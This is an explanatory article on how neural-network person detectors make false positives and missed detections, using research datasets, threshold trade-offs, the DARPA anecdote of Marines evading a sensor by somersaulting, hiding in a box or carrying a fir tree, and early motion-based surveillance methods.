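# Why person detectors mistake objects and animals for people, and miss people who do not look like their training images

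## How a person detector decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A person detector is a computer program that finds people in images. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Carmakers build person detectors into driver-assistance systems, ecologists use them to sort photographs from unattended cameras, and makers of home security cameras use them to pick out events that merit an alert. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules about heads or legs. Human annotators mark the people in a large collection of images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its boxes come close to the annotators' boxes.

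A detector can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a report of a person where there is none, as when a home camera sends an alert about a moth. A *missed person*, which technical papers call a "false negative", is a real person whom the detector does not report. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a sensor on Marines, some reached it inside a cardboard box and one behind a fir tree. The sensor reported none of them, so these were missed people. The two errors have different causes, and a change that reduces one often increases the other.

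### From the camera to the report

Many cameras run the detector only on images taken when a *motion trigger* senses a change in the view. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) describes this setup in camera traps, the weatherproof cameras that ecologists leave in the field. The camera records when it senses movement, and a program named MegaDetector later sorts the images into those with animals, people, vehicles or none of these, mostly so that researchers can discard the blank ones. If a person does not set off the trigger, the system misses them before the detector runs.

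The network's successive layers turn an image's pixels into *features*, which are numbers that measure how strongly some visual pattern is present in each part of the image. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger arrangements. The network then uses the features to produce candidate boxes. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes everywhere at once. YOLO26, a widely used type of one-stage detector presented in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), can output 8,400 candidates for a single image, each with four numbers for the box and one score for every class. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) says that detectors follow much the same logic whatever their design, first separating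 likely objects from background and then naming the objects.

One person usually gives rise to several overlapping candidates, so most detectors remove duplicates with a step called *non-maximum suppression*. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it too much. Overlap is usually measured by *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and a common limit is 0.5. This step can cause a miss. If two people of equal size stand side by side, and the second box lies a distance *d* to the right of the first, the overlap is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the width of a box. When *d* is less than a third of *w*, the overlap exceeds 0.5 and the person with the lower-scoring box is missed. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, found such deletions among the misses of a good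 street-scene detector. They also found the opposite error, where one pedestrian in an awkward pose kept two boxes because the boxes had very different shapes. YOLO26 can do without this step because Jocher and colleagues trained a second output to give a single box per object.

Last comes the *threshold*. The system reports the boxes whose score lies above it and drops the rest. (Some systems apply a very low threshold before removing duplicates as well, to save work.)

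### What the training images teach

Annotators draw boxes around people, and in some datasets around cars or animals too. Everything outside the boxes counts as background, so a lamp post becomes a negative example without anyone labeling it "not a person". Since an image contains far more background than people, many training procedures focus on *hard negatives*, the patches of background that the partly trained network scores highly as people.

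Under this arrangement, a detector gets worse when annotators miss people. Braun and colleagues tested this on their collection of more than 238,000 hand-labelled people, photographed from a moving car in 31 European cities. They deleted a quarter of the boxes at random and trained a detector on what was left. Its average miss rate, at matched rates of false positives, rose from 9.4% to 11.7%. A detector trained on three quarters of the data, properly labelled, reached 10.0%, so having fewer examples explains only part of the rise. The rest probably came from the people without boxes, who had served as examples of background. The researchers also added "person" boxes with nobody inside. Adding a fifth as many boxes as there were real ones, in random places, did no measurable harm. Adding only a tenth as many, around objects that an early version of another detector had taken for people, raised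 the miss rate to 12.7%. Boxes around lookalikes probably train the network to report lookalikes, whereas boxes in random places have little in common that it could learn.

During training, detectors in the YOLO family match each labelled person to grid points that fall inside the person's box. A tiny box may contain no grid points, in which case the network learns nothing from that person. Jocher and colleagues enlarge such boxes for the matching step to prevent this.

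Training rewards any cue that separates people from background in the training images, even if the cue has nothing to do with being a person. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new drawings with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. It had learned to use position, although shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have worked equally well on the training images.

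Position was a *shortcut feature* here, a visual cue that predicts the label in the training images but is not what makes something a star or a person. If nearly all the people in a training set stand upright on pavements, an upright outline and a pavement each help to separate people from background, and nothing in the training procedure requires the detector to look for a face or limbs. The surroundings alone can raise a score. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a network that relies on background areas may give overconfident answers on unfamiliar images with similar backgrounds.

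Ordinary testing does not reveal shortcuts. Researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training part and a test part, so a cue that works in one works in the other. To distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, they need an *out-of-distribution input*, which is an image, object or pose of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. Such inputs can be everyday scenes, such as a street at night. When Braun and colleagues trained a detector on daytime streets, its average miss rate was 14.5% by day and 33.4% at night. A detector trained on the same amount of night-time material had an average miss rate of 18.6% at night.

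A detector can make either error on an unfamiliar input, scoring a person in a rare pose too low or an unfamiliar object too high. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, argue that the second error is harder to train away. More pictures of people, in more poses, should reduce the misses, but no training set can cover everything that is not a person. They conclude that it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects absent from its training data. They are right that rejection cannot be guaranteed, but their conclusion is too strong as a description of everyday performance. A working detector rejects most unfamiliar objects, and researchers have since developed methods for flagging unknown ones.

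### From raw scores to "67% person"

The last layer of the network gives each class a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. One way to turn raw scores into percentages is the *softmax* function. If class *i* has the raw score $z_i$, its share is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a detector knows three labels and an image patch gets 2.1 for person, 0.3 for vehicle and 1.0 for animal. The exponentials are 8.17, 1.35 and 2.72, which add up to 12.23. "Person" gets 8.17/12.23, or 67%.

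Those three labels are a *closed label set*, a fixed list from which the model must choose. The 67% is the share "person" gets within that list, not a measure of how much the patch resembles a person. If we subtract 8 from each raw score, giving −5.9, −7.7 and −7.0, the softmax still gives "person" 67%, because only the differences between the scores count. A patch that matches no label well can therefore still be labelled "person" with fairly high confidence. If we instead keep the original scores and add a fourth label, "none of these", with a raw score of 3.0, its exponential is 20.09, the total rises to 32.32, and "person" falls to 25% although its raw score has not changed.

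Early detectors had no such fourth label and made so many false detections that engineers abandoned the design, according to Dhamija and colleagues. Later two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN added a background class. But Wu and colleagues note that in standard use, Faster R-CNN computes the background score and then ignores it, using only the highest score among the remaining classes. In the example above, a system with a threshold of 20% would still report a person at 25%, even though "none of these" has 62%.

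Many modern detectors convert each class's raw score separately, using a *sigmoid* function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A raw score of 2.1 for person becomes 0.89 whatever the vehicle and animal scores are, and all the scores can be low at once. Training on background pushes them down, and a raw score of −4 becomes 0.018. The lack of an alternative label therefore has a less direct effect. If a moth gets a high score for "person", it is because its features raised that score, not because "person" was the least bad of a few options.

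The sigmoid does not solve the problem, though. Dhamija and colleagues took detectors trained on 20 classes, which did not include elephants, and ran them on pictures containing unknown objects. Faster R-CNN, which uses a softmax and a background class, detected a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. RetinaNet, which scores each class separately, detected a cow with 0.77. These scores are also a reason not to treat confidence as the probability that a detection is correct. Older YOLO versions had an extra "objectness" score, meant to show whether a region contained any of the known objects, but it was high for many unknown objects too.

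An explicit alternative can still help an open-vocabulary detector, a newer kind of system that takes a written list of objects to look for each time it is used. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) tested one of these, YOLO-World, on crop images and found that adding an empty entry to the list substantially reduced false positives. Leaf edges and other clutter that weakly matched the target could match the empty entry instead.

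### Moving the threshold

In an invented example, a camera records ten images with five people in them. The detector gives the five people scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.58, 0.34 and 0.12. It also gives person scores to a moth (0.66), a coat on a hook (0.41) and a gatepost (0.29).

| Threshold | Missed people | Miss rate | False positives | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 0.3 |
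| 0.30 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 40% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The *miss rate* is the number of missed people divided by the number of people present. *False positives per image* is the number of false positives divided by the number of images, including those with nobody in them. No threshold gets both columns to zero, because the moth scores higher than three of the people. Getting both to zero would require different scores, which could come from other training images or another detector design.

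*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) describes 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many images the system processes. On video at 20 frames a second, it produces two false boxes every second. Some studies instead report *precision*, the share of detections that are correct. In *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification*, Fennell et al. (2022) found that MegaDetector, at a threshold of 0.9, detected 95% of the human images with 99% precision. But precision depends on how often people appear. If a thousand images produce ten false alerts, precision is 99% with 990 correct alerts and 50% with ten.

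Published counts of false positives can also include real pedestrians whose boxes were badly placed. Benchmarks commonly accept a detection only if its box overlaps an annotator's box by at least 0.5, so a badly placed box can count as both a false positive and a miss. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of pedestrian detectors across poses, uses this rule. In tests by Braun and colleagues, boxes that touched a labelled person or region made up about 40% to 60% of all false positives, depending on the threshold. The others included clothes, posters of people and reflections in shop windows.

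Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, separate these cases and call boxes unrelated to any pedestrian "ghost detections". They trained 44 detectors and looked for the threshold at which each missed the fewest clearly visible people within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs for emergency braking from 30 km/h. At that threshold, even the best detector by this measure produced 0.48 ghost detections per image.

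A threshold that suits one set of images may also balance the two kinds of error differently on another. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a detector and classifier for British wildlife whose developers tuned its thresholds on 4,626 familiar images, raising the detector's from 0.25 to 0.50. On images from outside the training distribution, the new settings labelled fewer empty pictures as animals, but the average share of each category that the system found fell from 0.866 to 0.813. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.888 to 0.889, so that figure alone would not have shown the trade-off.

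Lowering the threshold recovers only people whose boxes already have some score. At a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained still missed a nearby pedestrian.

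## Marines who reached a DARPA sensor unseen, in a box, behind a fir tree and by somersault

DARPA's test on Marines became widely known through Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who retells it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) as he heard it from Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a robot meant to detect people, so that its developers had data to train it on. On the seventh day, they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot before it detected him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Root: "Eight Marines — not a single one got detected."

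Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) adds that the robot stood in the centre of a traffic circle. It describes the last Marine as carrying branches instead of a tree, so it is unclear how much of him was covered.

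### The Squad X programme

A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in a programme called Squad X Core Technologies. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Seeks to Bring Technological Advances* (2015) had announced the programme. The sensors and precision weapons used in vehicles and aircraft were too heavy for infantry on foot, and DARPA wanted lighter versions. It asked for work in four areas: guided weapons, disruption of enemy communications and drones, navigation without GPS, and "squad sensing", or detecting threats at the pace of a moving squad. The trade publication Defense Update reported a sensing goal of 1,000 metres. If that was still the goal at the time of the game, the somersaulting Marines were well inside the intended range for their whole approach.

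A follow-on programme, Squad X Experimentation, which has since ended, combined the new sensors with ground and air robots. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes a week-long trial with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, by which time Root managed both programmes. The robots in a later trial carried ground radar, cameras, and live and simulated electronic surveillance tools, according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). DARPA's accounts of these trials show that a Squad X system could use more than a camera, but they do not mention the game, so they do not establish when or where it took place.

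DARPA has not published the algorithm, the sensor recordings or the false alarm rate. The press accounts do not report what the other three Marines did or whether anyone walked up to the robot normally on the seventh day. If the system would also have missed someone walking normally, because its threshold was too high or the distance too great, then the disguises were not the reason it failed.

Eight attempts are also a small sample. A system with a 31% chance of detecting each Marine would still miss all eight about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). But the system had many chances to detect each Marine. Even at walking pace, covering 300 metres takes more than three minutes, which gives about 200 images at one per second. If a single detection had been enough and the images were independent, a 1.5% chance per image would have caught a Marine 95% of the time. This is only a rough guide,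 because successive images of the same person are far from independent, but it suggests that the somersaulting Marines got persistently low scores and were not merely lucky.

A somersault shows the whole body in an unusual pose, a box hides the body, and a fir tree replaces part of its outline with foliage. Nobody outside the project knows which features this detector used, so we can only infer what a detector trained on walking people would lose in each case. But researchers have measured similar losses in other detectors.

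### Somersaults: a pose missing from the training data

A walking person has a tall, narrow outline, with the head at the top and the legs forming an upside-down V. Halfway through a somersault, the same person is about as wide as tall, with the head near the ground and the back uppermost. Skin, hair and uniform are still visible, so a detector that relied on skin or clothing would lose little of its evidence, but one that had learned to rely on the upright outline would lose most of it.

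*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) reports that about 85% of the people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs used to train many detectors, are upright. To measure the effect of such an imbalance, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ForestPersons*, built a collection of forest images for training search drones. They filmed volunteers standing, sitting and lying among trees, with cameras held at 1.5 to 2 metres, about the height at which a small drone would fly beneath the branches. The collection has 96,482 images from 377 video sequences, with 204,078 boxes around people. Annotators recorded each person's pose and how much of the person was visible. All images from one video went into the same part of the data, so a detector could not score well in testing by recognising a scene from training.

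Kim and colleagues then trained ten detectors twice, once on standing people alone and once on all poses. The table shows the results for three of them, including CZ Det, which was designed for drone images and zooms in on parts of each one. The scores are *average precision*, which combines precision with the share of people found across all confidence thresholds and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. Kim and colleagues averaged the score over several overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower it.

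| Detector | Poses in training | Standing | Sitting | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standing only | 58.0 | 47.0 | 42.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | All | 63.1 | 66.1 | 61.0 |
| YOLOv11 | Standing only | 60.1 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| YOLOv11 | All | 65.5 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| CZ Det | Standing only | 50.7 | 30.6 | 33.8 |
| CZ Det | All | 67.5 | 62.5 | 66.8 |

Leaving out the other poses also left fewer training examples, which probably explains why the scores for standing people fell too. Faster R-CNN's score fell by 5.1 points for standing people and 18.8 for people lying down, so roughly 14 points of the larger drop seem to come from the missing poses themselves. In example images, the Faster R-CNN trained on standing people responded mainly to upright shapes. This shortcut led it both to miss people on the ground and to report tree trunks as people.

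People who lie or crouch also take up less height in an image, and small people are harder to detect in any pose. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, separated the effects of pose and size with computer-generated construction sites. They rendered 200 scenes with people standing upright, then kept the same figures in the same places but changed their poses to ones taken from photographs of workers, such as kneeling or bending over. A detector trained on photographs of construction workers found 54.6% of the standing figures, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the posed ones.

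For 130 figures that were clear of their neighbours and the image edges, the gap was 29 points. Shrinking the standing figures to the height of the posed ones left a gap of 18 points, and enlarging the posed figures instead left 25. Height therefore explains only part of the gap, although a change of pose can also hide parts of the body. Swapping one set of standing human models for another also changed the share found by about 17 points, so the exact numbers may not carry over to photographs.

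Agarwal and colleagues also found a reason why unusual poses can be scarce in training data even when cameras record them. Their company, which makes robots for building solar farms, used software to find workers in its images, estimate the positions of their joints and discard uncertain estimates. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only about 2% of the people the software kept. These poses passed the filter at between 0.26 and 0.66 times the rate of other poses, depending on which of four methods was used to identify them. The methods can mislabel poses, so the true rate is uncertain, but all four showed unusual poses passing less often. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping the box drawn around a person for detector training even if the joint estimate is poor. They have not yet tested whether this helps.

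Smaller differences in posture also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities and found that people with their legs together, as is typical when standing still, were harder to detect than people with their legs apart, as in walking.

If detectors fail because they rely on a person's outline, one that uses another feature should do better. Ono built a camera that ignores shape and classifies each pixel as clothing or not. It measures light in four narrow bands, three visible and one at the edge of the near infrared, where common fabrics reflect light differently from most backgrounds. In a simulated rescue scene, it reached an average precision of 93.5%, compared with 53.8% for the best conventional detector. In a basic outdoor test, it detected 71 of 84 garments. Such a camera should be able to detect a somersaulting Marine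 if it classifies his uniform as clothing, but it would miss one inside a box because the box would hide his uniform.

### The cardboard box: no outline to find

A somersaulting Marine is still visible, so better training could teach a detector to recognise the person in the image. A box that covers the head, body and legs hides almost all of the person, so a report of no person correctly matches what is visible. Adding kneeling, lying or rolling people to the training data would not change this. If developers labelled boxes with people inside as "person", the detector would probably start reporting ordinary boxes as people too, because they look the same.

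A person watching the traffic circle would realise that someone was in the box without seeing a human outline, either from seeing it cross the road or from hearing giggling inside it. A detector that compares successive images could use the movement, but it would still need some way to tell that the box held a person.

Most hidden people are only partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* measured how the miss rate changed when each of 17 points on the body was hidden. With a threshold of 0.25, a pedestrian detector called ALFNet missed 34.1% of people overall. Its miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 21.0 points for the left hip and only 4.4 for the nose. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector in the comparison, had much smaller differences of 6.4 points for the ankle, 5.7 for the hip and 2.5 for the nose.

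This suggests that the lower body matters more than the face, but the comparison was not controlled. A nose counts as hidden when a pedestrian faces away from the camera, even if the rest of the body is in plain view. An ankle is more often hidden because a car or another person is in the way, and other joints may be hidden too. The figures therefore do not measure the effect of hiding only the ankles. But they fit the idea that a box over the legs and hips hides much of what a pedestrian detector uses, even if the head sticks out.

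In *ForestPersons*, annotators gave each person one of four visibility levels: 20 for someone almost unrecognisable behind vegetation or terrain, 40 for partly hidden but identifiable, 70 for mostly visible and 100 for fully visible. Detectors did better as visibility rose, whether people were standing, sitting or lying. These detectors had trained on forest images with many hidden people, so the difficulty did not come only from unfamiliar scenes. (The levels are rough. Six other annotators who labelled a sample of the images agreed with the original levels only about 62% of the time, against about 89% for pose.)

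Kim and colleagues recommend a low threshold for rescue work, since a searcher would rather check a false alarm than leave someone behind. But even with every box accepted, one of their detectors, SSD, found fewer people than the best ones did. A detector trained on ForestPersons also made 13 false alarms in 193 forest images with nobody in them.

### The fir tree, and camouflage in woodland

Unlike the box, the fir tree may have left parts of the Marine visible between the branches, and perhaps his legs below them, but the needles and twigs would have broken up his outline. Vegetation mostly counts as background in training, so it may lower the detector's score for a person. A detector trained only on people walking on bare ground would have had no examples of a person partly hidden by a tree.

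The seasonal tests in *ForestPersons* come close to this situation. When Kim and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on winter images, where few leaves hide people, its average precision was 61.5 on winter images and 18.7 on summer ones. Training only on summer images gave 65.7 in summer and 34.6 in winter, and training on all seasons gave 65.9 in summer and 64.0 in winter. Snow and light also change the background between seasons, and the summer-trained detector sometimes mistook snowy ground for people. But the winter-trained detector often missed people in dense summer foliage, as one would expect if it had never learned what a partly covered person looks like.

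Larger general collections of training images help only partly. Kim and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with the usual overlap requirement of 0.5. When trained on people in COCO, it scored 82.5 on COCO's own test images and 66.9 on the forest images. When trained on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, it scored 62.5 on that collection's test images and 15.1 on the forest images. Training on ForestPersons raised the forest score to 92.7. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues had already released 76,000 labelled images of people in farm environments, because the existing large collections showed streets and highways. They listed cover by vegetation and unusual poses among the main difficulties.

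Military researchers had recognised the problem well before that. In *Into the woods*, Boult, Micheals and colleagues (2001) described a surveillance system, partly funded by DARPA, for finding camouflaged people in forests and fields. They noted that programs for tracking people commonly assumed an upright target and discarded anything else. They argued that this would not work in woodland, where intruders are partly covered and often not upright, and that labels based on simple shape, size or orientation would probably fail. One of their images shows a sniper practically invisible in grass three to five metres from the camera.

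Their system looked for changes in the scene rather than trying to recognise people. It compared each new image with stored reference images and grouped the pixels that had changed by more than a set amount. This can reveal a sniper who crawls less than ten centimetres a minute, as long as the system does not come to treat him as part of the background. But leaves, insects and patches of sunlight also change the image. About 60% of the system's false alarms came from unimportant movements and 30% from light and shadow.

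The Institute for Defense Analyses tested a 1998 version of the system on video from Fort Benning, a US Army base. The system detected every target in both the forest scene and the field with the sniper. Boult and colleagues then counted only the system's higher-confidence detections. In the forest, this removed all false alarms from about 15,000 images but lowered the detection rate from 100% to 76%. In the sniper scene, the rate fell to 82%. The evaluators first marked many detections as false alarms, but when they looked more carefully, they found people they had missed.

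In more recent work, colour and outline are still unreliable cues for detecting people in natural camouflage. For *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) flew a drone over a trail and the edge of a wood. From 117 metres, a standard detector's 16 highest-scoring boxes included a walking person in up to 92% of images. For a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes, the figure in their flights ranged from 0 to 7.5%. The detector examined each image separately, so it could not have used the walker's movement directly. Clothing, posture and position against the background are more likely to explain the difference, but the flights did not separate these factors and covered only one site and very few people.

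Combining many views from a drone can reveal people behind real trees. As the drone moves, leaves near the camera shift against the ground, so software can blend the images to blur the leaves and keep the ground sharp. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier system by Schedl and colleagues that did this with heat images and found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert on set flight paths. It needed people to stay still and be warmer than their surroundings. Colour images have so far done less well. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) reports an average precision of 80.5% with 18 false positives on scenes from this line of research, compared with 92.2% and two false positives for the heat-based method. The 80.5% figure excludes people whom the reconstruction did not reveal at all. Neither method would easily expose a Marine who walks towards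 a single ground sensor with branches in front of him, because the sensor never gets a view past them.

### Brittleness, and opponents who adapt

Scharre attributes the Marines' success to *distributional shift*, also called the out-of-distribution problem, because the system had been trained on people walking and the Marines did something else. He calls such algorithms brittle and warns against mistaking good performance on a particular task for a general understanding of it.

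The mismatch with training images explains the somersaults best, since adding the missing poses to the training data clearly helped in the forest experiments. It also explains the fir tree fairly well. It only partly explains the box, because the image of a moving box, though surely unlike the training data, also lacked the information the system could have learned to use.

Detectors can usually still find some people in poses missing from their training images. Faster R-CNN trained only on standing people had an average precision of 42.2 for people lying down. If the DARPA system missed two somersaulting Marines throughout a 300-metre approach, something besides the unfamiliar pose may have contributed, such as a small set of training images from one squad, the distance, or a rule that required several detections before an alert. It is impossible to say which without the recordings.

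Scharre's other point is that a military system faces people who want to defeat it. "People will always have the ability to evolve," he told Task & Purpose. This makes an average score on a fixed test less reassuring. A lost hiker does not choose a pose because the detector handles it badly, whereas a Marine can try several and keep the one that works. Developers can add somersaults to the training data after the game, but the next opponent may crawl or carry a different object. The Marines did have an advantage that an enemy might lack, having spent six days in front of the system. On the other hand, they needed no technical knowledge and nothing more elaborate than a box or a tree. (Researchers have also made patterns that are deliberately optimised to mislead detectors, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the Marines used any.)

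Scharre cautioned in 2023 that the field was moving quickly and that the test did not show what AI could do by then. Later measurements support him. Detectors trained on varied poses, seasons and degrees of cover find most people in a forest, including many who are lying down. They do worse when vegetation hides most of the body, and a motionless person in earth colours is still very hard to find from the air. DARPA's spokesperson said the team's next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures and did not mention whether anyone had tried to hide.

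## Walking people, running dogs and detectors that use motion

DARPA has not disclosed whether the robot in the Marines' game used movement, but it had funded systems that did. One was Video Surveillance and Monitoring (VSAM), which Carnegie Mellon University and the Sarnoff Corporation ran from 1997 to 1999. The project aimed to let one operator watch a large area through many cameras. *A System for Video Surveillance and Monitoring* (Collins, Lipton and colleagues, 2000) describes the resulting system, which used 14 cameras on the Carnegie Mellon campus.

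A detector that uses motion could report something as a person because of how it moves, but only if it classifies the movement itself. Many systems use movement only to find an object, then classify the object by its shape.

### Moving blobs and their outlines

To find objects, the VSAM system marked a pixel as moving if its brightness differed by more than a set amount from both previous images. This usually catches only parts of an object, since the middle of a plain grey coat looks the same from one image to the next. The system therefore drew a box around each cluster of moving pixels and compared everything in the box with a stored picture of the empty scene, a step called *background subtraction*. The pixels that differed formed a *blob*, which is a silhouette with no detail inside.

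To keep up with changing daylight, the system blended a little of each new image into the stored picture wherever nothing was moving:

$$B_{n+1} = \alpha B_n + (1-\alpha) I_n$$

Here $B_n$ is the stored brightness of a pixel, $I_n$ is its brightness in the new image, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the stored picture changes. The system treated a pixel as moving only if it differed from its stored brightness by more than about five times its usual variation, so a pixel on a flickering leaf had to change more than a pixel on a wall.

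A small neural network then labelled each blob as a person, a group of people or a vehicle. It had four inputs: the blob's area, the proportions of its box, its *dispersedness* (the perimeter squared divided by the area), and the camera's zoom. None of these measures movement. Collins and colleagues trained the network to give zero for all three labels when shown swaying trees and other clutter, and the system rejected any blob whose highest output was below a threshold.

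Dispersedness does not depend on size, because doubling an object's width and height multiplies both the squared perimeter and the area by four. It is lowest for a circle and rises as the outline becomes more ragged. The table gives the value for some invented shapes.

| Shape | Perimeter | Area | Perimeter² / area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1 | 6.28 | 3.14 | 12.6 |
| Square, 1 by 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
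| Upright rectangle, 1 by 3 | 8 | 3 | 21.3 |
| Body of 1 by 1.5 on two legs of 0.3 by 1.5 | 11 | 2.4 | 50.4 |
| Upright rectangle with four branches of 0.5 by 0.05 | 12 | 3.1 | 46.5 |
| Upright rectangle with twelve such branches | 20 | 3.3 | 121.2 |

Turning the 1-by-3 rectangle on its side, so that it resembles a car, leaves its value at 21.3. A walking person gets a higher value than a car because the gap between the legs adds a lot of perimeter and no area. Branches have a similar effect. Each one adds 1 to the perimeter and only 0.025 to the area, so a trunk with four branches gets nearly the same value as the walker. A rule that accepted everything above 35 as a person would accept the walker and the trunks with four and twelve branches.

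The VSAM network could do better than such a rule because it combined four inputs and had clutter among its training examples. In the test by Collins and colleagues, it correctly labelled 99.5% of 430 single people, 99.4% of 508 vehicles and 88.5% of 96 groups, but it correctly rejected only 64.5% of 48 false alarms. It labelled the other 17 or so as targets, though the published figures do not show how many it labelled as people and how many as vehicles. False alarms made up about 4% of the test and caused about half of the errors, so the overall accuracy of 96.9% would probably have been lower on a windy day, when there would be more of them.

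The system had no label for animals. Collins and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on an object's estimated size in metres, which they say worked surprisingly well. It classified anything less than 1.1 metres wide and between 0.5 and 2.5 metres tall as a person, so a dog 0.6 metres tall and one metre long would count as a person. The rule for groups allowed widths from 1.1 to 2.2 metres, so a deer 1.5 metres long would count as a group of people.

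The system did use movement to remove false alarms. It added up how far each blob had travelled and reset the total to zero when the blob turned back. A swaying branch never builds up a large total, but a person or a dog crossing a car park does, so this filter helps against foliage but not against animals. It could also reject a person who stands in one place and waves.

Collins and colleagues describe another measure, which judges movement more directly. They subtracted the motion of the whole blob from the motion of each pixel and averaged what was left. The average was very low for a car, whose parts all move together, and much higher for a person, whose arms and legs swing in a regular rhythm. They expected this to separate vehicles from people and animals, but not people from animals.

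### The symmetry of a walk

To tell a person from a dog by movement, a system needs some property that differs between their gaits. Cutler and Davis (2000), in *Robust Real-Time Periodic Motion Detection, Analysis, and Applications*, used symmetry. Their method finds a moving object, follows it from image to image and cuts it out of each one. It then centres the cut-outs and scales them to the same size, so that the object appears to move on the spot. Next, it compares every cut-out with every other:

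$$S(t_1,t_2) = \sum_{x,y} \left| O_{t_1}(x,y) - O_{t_2}(x,y) \right|$$

$O_t(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel at position $(x,y)$ in the cut-out from time $t$. A low $S$ means the object looked much the same at the two times. Because tracking is never exact, the method also shifts one cut-out by a few pixels in each direction and keeps the lowest $S$.

Cutler and Davis plotted these values on a square chart, with time along both axes and a dark point wherever the object looked similar at two times. The main diagonal is always dark because every image matches itself. If the object repeats its movement, more dark lines run parallel to the diagonal. A walking person produces these lines twice per cycle, because a step with the left leg looks much like a step with the right.

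A walk also looks similar when played backwards. The legs open and close through roughly the same positions, so an image from just before they pass each other resembles one from just after. This produces a second set of dark lines, at right angles to the diagonal. When Cutler and Davis filmed a running black Labrador, its chart had only the lines parallel to the diagonal, because no two images within one cycle of its stride looked alike.

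The method turns the charts into labels by measuring how well each chart matches a shifted copy of itself. The best-matching shifts formed a regular grid, which was turned by 45 degrees for people and was upright and square for the running dog. The method labels a chart "other" if it fits neither grid and "person" if it fits both.

Cutler and Davis used 55 video sequences of people, 30 of vehicles and four of dogs, each just over three seconds long. Most of the people and vehicles were filmed from aircraft. In one sequence, taken from about 1,500 feet, a running person measured only 12 by 7 pixels, too few to show a face or hands. The chart still showed a clear rhythm of 1.3 cycles per second, with another peak at 2.6 because the left and right steps look alike. A car crossing a parking lot had no such rhythm.

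Simpler tests can detect a rhythm where there is none. Cutler and Davis applied two standard statistical tests to sequences of objects without periodic motion, and in most cases both tests detected a rhythm with high confidence. These tests assume that the overall level of similarity stays steady, but it doesn't if the light or the viewing angle changes as a car drives past. The grid avoids this problem because it requires many matches at regular intervals.

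Four dog sequences are too few to show how often the method mistakes a dog for a person. A method that was wrong half the time would still get all four right about once in sixteen attempts. The dogs were also running, which is probably the easiest case. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs move alternately, so the two halves of the stride look much alike from the side, as they do in a walking person. A trotting dog might therefore fit the grid for people. Kangaroos move both hind legs together when they hop, and it is hard to predict which grid they would fit, if any.

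Some objects would also fit the grid for people. Cutler and Davis generated images of a pendulum swinging from side to side, which produced the same type of grid as a walking person. A hanging sign that swings at about the rate of a human stride could therefore be mistaken for a person, unless the system also required the object to travel, as VSAM did. That requirement would not exclude a trotting dog, which travels and would fit the same grid.

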